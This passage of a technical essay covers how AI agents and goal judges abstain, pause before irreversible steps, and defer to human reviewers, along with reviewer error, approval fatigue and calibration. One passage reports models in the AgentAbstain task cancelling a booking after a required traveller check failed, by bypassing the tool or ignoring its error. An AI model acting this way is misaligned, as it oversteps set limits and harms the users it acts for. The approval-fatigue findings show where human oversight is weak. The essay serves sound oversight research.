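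The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run either. Suppose the algorithm draws K validators at random from the surviving policies, then draws a rival in the same way. Each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the chance that the rival disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), however many steps the run has. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees a single way of drawing validators that achieves this bound against every surviving policy.

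Task length can still matter indirectly. If the agent uses a different rule at each step, the class of policies grows with the number of steps. The largest possible loss also grows if every step can add to it. The guarantee also requires more data for randomized policies. Halving the bounds takes about four times as many complete recordings for deterministic policies, and about sixteen times as many for randomized ones at the proven rate.

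### How much of the gap to the expert it closed

Goel, Pei and Wang tested a practical version in five simulated environments. The agent learned from 30 complete recordings of an expert in the familiar environment, and the expert took over whenever the agent stopped. They set the budget so that the agent stopped in at most 5% of a separate set of familiar runs. They then measured how far this arrangement closed the gap in score between an agent that never stops and the expert in the new environment.

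| Environment | What changed | Gap recovered | Handovers in familiar runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor power cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The recovered share includes reward the expert earned after taking over. With the heavier pendulum, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the learner at some point in 96% of runs, so the expert probably earned much of that reward. An operator who read only the last column might expect a handover in one run out of forty, but would get one in nearly every run.

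Choosing validators carefully mattered less than the theory suggests. In four of the five environments, validators drawn at random did about as well as chosen ones, and so did a simple rule that stops when enough candidate policies disagree with the base policy. On Pendulum, however, random validators left 27% of the gap, while chosen ones left 0.2%.

The validators' ability to disagree in new situations mattered more. On BipedalWalker, validators that were near-copies of the base policy recovered only 16% of the gap. The 51% in the table came from validators that the researchers also trained to act differently from the base policy on recordings from the new environment. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every recorded situation, so copies learned to do the same and never triggered a stop.

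Adding up small differences also mattered where policies were random. On Space Invaders, when the agent handed over in 5% of familiar runs, this method recovered 68% of the gap, compared with 4% for counting only the steps where the policies' most likely actions differed.

The method helped little when the change didn't lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. With motor power cut only to 60%, or with wind, it recovered 11% to 14% of the gap on BipedalWalker. After a single shove at the start of a run, it recovered nothing, because the later situations looked familiar. The learner can also stop too late for the expert to help. In a variant of Space Invaders, a late handover left the score lower than if the learner had continued.

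The guarantee also requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the agent goes into use, and it doesn't account for the expert's time. Like Rejectron's guarantee, it doesn't limit how often the agent stops in the new environment if the change is large. Its bound on stopping again adds the total variation distance, here between the expert's runs in the two environments, which can be close to 1 for long runs. For example, if each step independently has a 5% chance of being of a kind that never occurred before, 92% of 50-step runs contain at least one such step.

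### Where to put the checkpoints

An agent that stopped at every disagreement would interrupt the user over steps she could easily reverse. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents to pause at "critical points", which are irreversible actions such as submitting a form or completing a payment. Their previous model never went past such a point, but the new ones do once the user approves.

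The training examples vary in whether the user has given permission to submit a form, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. If the user hasn't given permission, the agent fills in the form and asks before submitting it. Otherwise, it asks only for missing information and then submits. A separate verifier checks whether every training run follows these rules, and the researchers discard runs that don't.

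Requiring permission wouldn't have prevented the flight's cancellation, because the user had asked for it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) bases the pause on the preconditions of the next operation rather than the model's general confidence. If a required input is missing, or the agent can't verify some fact or lacks authorisation, the pause blocks the next tool call. The agent then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task over, and records which condition failed. In the flight example, the precondition would be an available window seat on the next departure.

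Writing a precondition into the instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the AgentAbstain task with the broken traveller check, five of the seven models that Liu and colleagues describe cancelled the booking anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 confirmed the traveller's identity from the account record instead of calling the required tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the error and ignored it. It would be safer for the software that executes tool calls to enforce the condition, so that the model can't bypass it.

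A designer could also apply Chow's rule partway through a task. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that abandons a line of reasoning once its estimated chance of a correct answer falls below the value of a fallback. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, abstaining on 90% of the problems raised the accuracy of one model's remaining answers from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best competing method. The proof that the rule beats never abstaining assumes that the chance of success is known exactly.

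The rule also gives the fallback a fixed value. This works for reasoning, because abandoning it changes nothing, but not for the flight, because the user has no seat if the agent hands over after cancelling her old one. An agent that acts on the world would have to recalculate the value of stopping before each irreversible step.

### Applying the method to goal judgments

When an agent judges whether an outcome satisfies its instructions, competing readings of those instructions can serve as validators. The agent keeps several readings that fit the user's past decisions and, at a checkpoint before each irreversible step, checks whether all of them permit the step. On the shared drive, moving a folder to the archive needs no checkpoint if the user can move it back, but deleting the original and telling the client that the project is closed both need one. The agent should do any search that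 might reveal a problem, such as looking for the client's sign-off, before the checkpoint.

The experiments suggest that asking the same model five times whether the next step is acceptable would produce near-copies of one reading, much like those on BipedalWalker. It is probably better to ask for readings that fit every past decision but forbid the step the agent is about to take. Somebody still has to discard absurd readings like the weekday rule.

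The theorem covers little of this arrangement. Its proof requires the agent to stop at the first disagreement of any kind. An agent that checks only irreversible steps may already have done something the user would not have done, and may have reached a situation that appears in none of her recordings. There may also be no recordings of her in the new situation. If there are, they would usually contain more than the theorem requires, because a log of which folders moved also records what she did, and the designer could use it as labelled examples.

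The guarantee also weakens if no candidate reading matches the user's rule exactly. If the best policy in the class differs from the expert's in 1% of runs, the bounds on stopping and on extra cost each gain a term of √0.01, or 10%, before constant factors.

Adding up small differences is also risky at a checkpoint. Suppose the base policy is certain to delete a folder, while a validator would delete it with 82% probability and otherwise ask. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is about 0.094, which is within a budget of 0.1, so the agent could delete the folder without asking. A designer would need a much smaller budget for irreversible steps than for other steps, but the theorem provides only one budget for the whole run.

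Finally, like the guarantees for agents with a mentor, this guarantee is only as good as the person the agent copies. If the user usually cancels flights before looking for replacements, an agent that copies her can leave her without a flight and still satisfy the guarantee.

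## What a human reviewer can and cannot settle

Most guarantees so far either don't cover cases on which the judge abstains or assume that a person immediately gives the right verdict on them. Reviewers have limited time and make mistakes, and some of the cases they receive have no right verdict.

### Review hours and the error of the whole system

Suppose a company's agents finish 2,000 tasks a day and its judge has 90% coverage. The judge abstains on 200 outcomes, which go to human reviewers. At three minutes per outcome, the reviews take ten hours. At 50% coverage, the reviewers get 1,000 outcomes and need 50 hours. If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, the company needs two reviewers in the first case and nine in the second.

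Let φ be the coverage, R the selective risk and h the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases. The share of final verdicts that are wrong is

$$\text{system error}=\varphi R+(1-\varphi)h.$$

The table assumes a selective risk of 1% throughout.

| Coverage | Outcomes reviewed | Hours | Wrong verdicts if reviewers err on 5% | Wrong verdicts if reviewers err on 15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 28 (1.4%) | 48 (2.4%) |
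| 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 60 (3.0%) | 160 (8.0%) |

The judge meets the same 1% target in all four cases, but the company's error rate ranges from 1.4% to 8%. Lower coverage usually lowers the selective risk, but here the reviewers add more errors than this can remove. The judge makes only 18 errors at 90% coverage, so deferring 800 more outcomes can remove at most 18, while reviewers who err on 5% of those 800 add 40.

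If the company can review 200 outcomes a day and coverage falls to 50%, as it did for the disagreement judge after the merger, 800 outcomes a day go unreviewed. After five days, the backlog is 4,000 outcomes, or 20 days' work. Reviewers who tried to keep up would have 36 seconds for each outcome. Deciding each outcome by a majority vote of three reviewers would triple the hours. It would cut a 15% error rate to about 6%, but only if the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

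### Asking only where the reviewer does better

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed in *Predict Responsibly* that a model should consider the reviewer's weaknesses when it decides whether to abstain, which they call learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented kind of melanoma, so an ordinary abstention rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide anyway. They show that learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention when the reviewer's expected error is the same on every case.

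Write r(x) for the probability that the judge's verdict on outcome x is wrong, h(x) for the probability that the reviewer's would be, and c for the cost of a review relative to a wrong verdict. The best rule is then to defer when

$$r(x) > h(x)+c.$$

If a review takes three minutes and a wrong verdict takes forty minutes to repair, c, the ratio of the two, is 7.5%. The archiving judge has a conditional risk of 8% on 100 outcomes and about 35% on another 300. With a perfect reviewer, it should defer all 400, because both risks exceed 7.5%. With a reviewer who errs on 5% of cases, the cut-off rises to 12.5%, and the judge should decide the 100 lower-risk outcomes itself. If the reviewer errs on 30% of the other 300, the cut-off for those is 37.5%, and the judge should decide them too, although about a third of its verdicts on them will be wrong.

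This conflicts with a target for selective risk. A judge that decided all 1,000 outcomes would have a selective risk of 12%, far above a 2% target, even though deferring would cost more. A designer who cares about the final verdicts can certify their error rate instead. The binomial bound applies to the judge and reviewers together, as long as the reviewers work the same way during calibration as in ordinary use.

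Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a rule. They give the model one extra output, "defer", next to its possible verdicts. If the model assigns probability p(y) to the correct verdict and p(defer) to deferring, the loss on a training case is

$$-\log p(y)-\mathbb{1}[\text{expert was right}]\,\log p(\text{defer}).$$

The training loss rewards the correct verdict in each case, and also rewards deferring in cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss produces a model that defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's own best verdict.

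A designer could instead train the judge alone, estimate the reviewer's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that the judge then can't adapt to the reviewer. In their example, the expert is always right on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. A model trained alone has to fit both groups with that line and probably fits neither, while training it with the expert lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. Joint training probably helps less with a large language model, which could fit both groups.

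Leaving the larger group to a person also takes many hours. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes a version that limits the share of cases deferred. To defer at most 10%, the designer scores held-out cases by how much more likely the reviewer is to be right than the judge, finds the score that only the top tenth exceed, and defers new cases that score above it. The limit holds only while new cases resemble the held-out ones. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that covers several experts with different costs. With this approach, a judge could send questions about signatures to the account manager and questions about open tasks to the project manager.

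The training data must contain both the reviewer's verdict and the correct verdict for the same cases. In goal judgments, the correct verdict is the user's. If the user is also the reviewer, her error rate can only mean how often her hurried answers differ from those she would give after careful review.

### How people respond when a judge abstains

Learning-to-defer methods usually rely on decisions that people made while working alone. In two experiments, people decided differently when they knew a machine had abstained.

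Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's prediction was right for half. For 20 images they were told nothing, for 20 only that the model had deferred, for 20 only its prediction, and for 20 both.

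People classified 58.4% of images correctly when they received no message. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy on average. Shown without the deferral message, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly but lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified. A judge that abstains should therefore probably not show reviewers its tentative verdict.

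The low accuracy matters more to a designer than the effect of the message, because it shows that reviewer error has to be measured on deferred cases. Individual volunteers who had labelled a broader set of these images were right 96.1% of the time. The deferred images were much harder, and people did no better than chance on the ones the model got wrong. If the company's reviewers did as badly on their 200 deferred outcomes as people did without a message, the system error would be about 5%, instead of the 1.4% it would be if they were wrong 5% of the time.

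The second experiment found a harmful effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly assigned group saw all the model's predictions. For the other, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and instead showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers would withhold a prediction.

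| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference. Among clinicians who had never used such tools, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had used them. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference between the groups was significant.

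They suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it wasn't. Alternatively, the causes the model did show may have come to mind more easily. A goal judge that reports on each requirement separately could create the same problem. If its report lists "tasks closed" and "files complete" but gives no verdict on the sign-off, a reviewer may take the omission to mean that nothing is wrong. Bondi and colleagues' model withheld its only answer, which may be one reason their deferral message helped.

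### Requests that people stop reading

Participants in those experiments made a limited number of decisions and knew that the experiments were about those decisions. People who supervise coding agents approve commands all day while trying to do something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which these people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

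Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. But neither the lower stakes nor Anthropic's motive easily explains why the refusal rate fell as sessions went on.

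Developers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a judge that asks mainly about consequential outcomes may get better answers.

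People also think harder about some kinds of question than others. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of that difference is reasonable, because most individual commands are harmless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a whole plan as one way to interrupt people less often.

Reviewing deferred outcomes may dull attention less than approving commands does, because a much larger share of deferred outcomes are bad. But if attention does fall with volume, h rises as coverage falls, and the 50% row in the capacity table is too optimistic. A company can check this by planting known failures and counting how many the reviewers catch. Showing a reviewer the same outcome twice is a weaker test, because a reviewer who approves everything would still give consistent answers.

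### When the evidence doesn't settle the outcome

A 15% error rate could mean that reviewers make careless mistakes on every kind of case, which more time or better training would reduce. It could also mean that they're always right on 70% of cases and have to guess on the other 30%, where only more evidence would help.

Agents often ask people to judge things they can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

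The equivalent for a finished task is a report that reads "12 projects archived". A reviewer can't judge that without a list of the folders, the state of each one before and after the move, and the source of each sign-off. The layout of this information may matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study that isolates the effect of layout, in which 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 actions using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contain the same facts, but one presents them in chronological order and the other arranges them around their cumulative consequences. A designer could use the same comparison to test a review screen.

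The folder alone may not show whether a sign-off is genuine, however well the screen presents the outcome. Reviewers need to be able to answer "I can't tell" and say what is missing. The agent can then search for it, or the company can pass the case to somebody who knows, such as the account manager who spoke to the client. If the form accepts only "satisfied" and "not satisfied", reviewers who can't tell have to guess, and their guesses are recorded as labels. The agent should also keep the original files until the review is over, because deleting them may destroy the evidence.

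### Cases without a settled answer

More evidence doesn't settle a contested case such as the unsigned project. A reviewer can decide it, but the value of that decision depends on whether the reviewer had the authority to make it. If outcomes go to whoever is free, the project manager may approve one that the account manager would reject. The result of a vote among three reviewers would mostly depend on which department had more people on shift.

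People disagree about ordinary actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Among the 34 who had to approve every action, 12 allowed the assistant to delete an old work timesheet permanently and 22 refused. Thirty allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. The 34 approved 40.3% of the actions outside the assigned tasks.

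Some of those approvals were probably inattentive, since each person spent under two and a half minutes on average on the whole day's decisions. Others may have been sincere, so Yan distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted it. For example, eleven of the 34 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Even if some of them wanted it, their approval doesn't show that the original request covered it, and a judge that learned from those labels might accept unrequested purchases.

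When cases are contested, it's often better to clarify the instruction than to keep judging outcomes. Suppose 40 of the company's 200 daily deferrals concern unsigned projects, and reviewers spend two hours a day on them and decide them inconsistently. If the director decides once that a project needs a client signature, and somebody adds this to the agent's instructions, the judge can decide most of these cases.

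People may be reluctant to commit to such rules, though. Yan asked 35 participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The categories were as broad as "spend money", so somebody who would pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass had little reason to choose "allow" or "never". A narrow question about a real folder might be easier to settle, but Yan didn't test that.

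Whoever sets a rule may reasonably change it after seeing its consequences. Recording who made each decision, when and why makes it possible to find the affected labels later. The reason matters most for rejections because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, refusing one action is different from ruling out a whole approach.

### Returning reviewed cases to calibration

The calibration set has to represent all the cases the judge will handle. Adding the reviewers' verdicts that the company has already paid for would skew it toward deferred cases, the ones on which the judge was least confident.

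Suppose the company's judge is wrong on 1% of the 1,800 outcomes it decides and would be wrong on 35% of the 200 it defers if forced to answer. Its base risk is then 88 errors in 2,000, or 4.4%, but an estimate from the deferred labels alone would be 35%. If the designer mixes those labels into the old calibration set, borderline outcomes are over-represented, so the estimated risk of every more lenient threshold is too high and the judge keeps deferring too often. The designer also can't use the deferred labels to measure selective risk at the current threshold. That risk could rise from 1% to 5.5%, as it did after the merger, without changing any deferred label.

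(Under realizability, the disagreement judge doesn't have this problem, because labels for the cases it decides would add nothing.)

A simple remedy is to pick a random 1% of all outcomes before the judge sees them and have people label them all. That gives 20 outcomes a day, about 18 of which the judge will decide. Reviewers would have seen the other two anyway, so the extra work is 54 minutes a day. After about 33 working days, the company has about 600 labeled outcomes that the judge decided, the number on which the archiving judge's threshold narrowly passed its test for a 2% target. As with other reference verdicts, the reviewers should label these cases before they see the judge's answers.

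These labels need more care than ordinary reviews. Habitual approval is more dangerous than random slips, which can make a good judge fail its test, because it can let a bad judge pass. Suppose 10% of the judge's acceptances are wrong, and its reviewers catch failures as rarely as Anthropic's testers did. The reviewers would record an error rate of about 1.4%, which could meet a 2% target with enough labels. The designer might then loosen the threshold, and the same reviewers would approve the additional errors. With only twenty outcomes a day, two people can label each one independently and discuss any differences.

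When a decision changes the instruction, the old labels on the affected cases are no longer correct. After the director's ruling, somebody has to relabel every unsigned project in the calibration set, and the designer has to retest the threshold.
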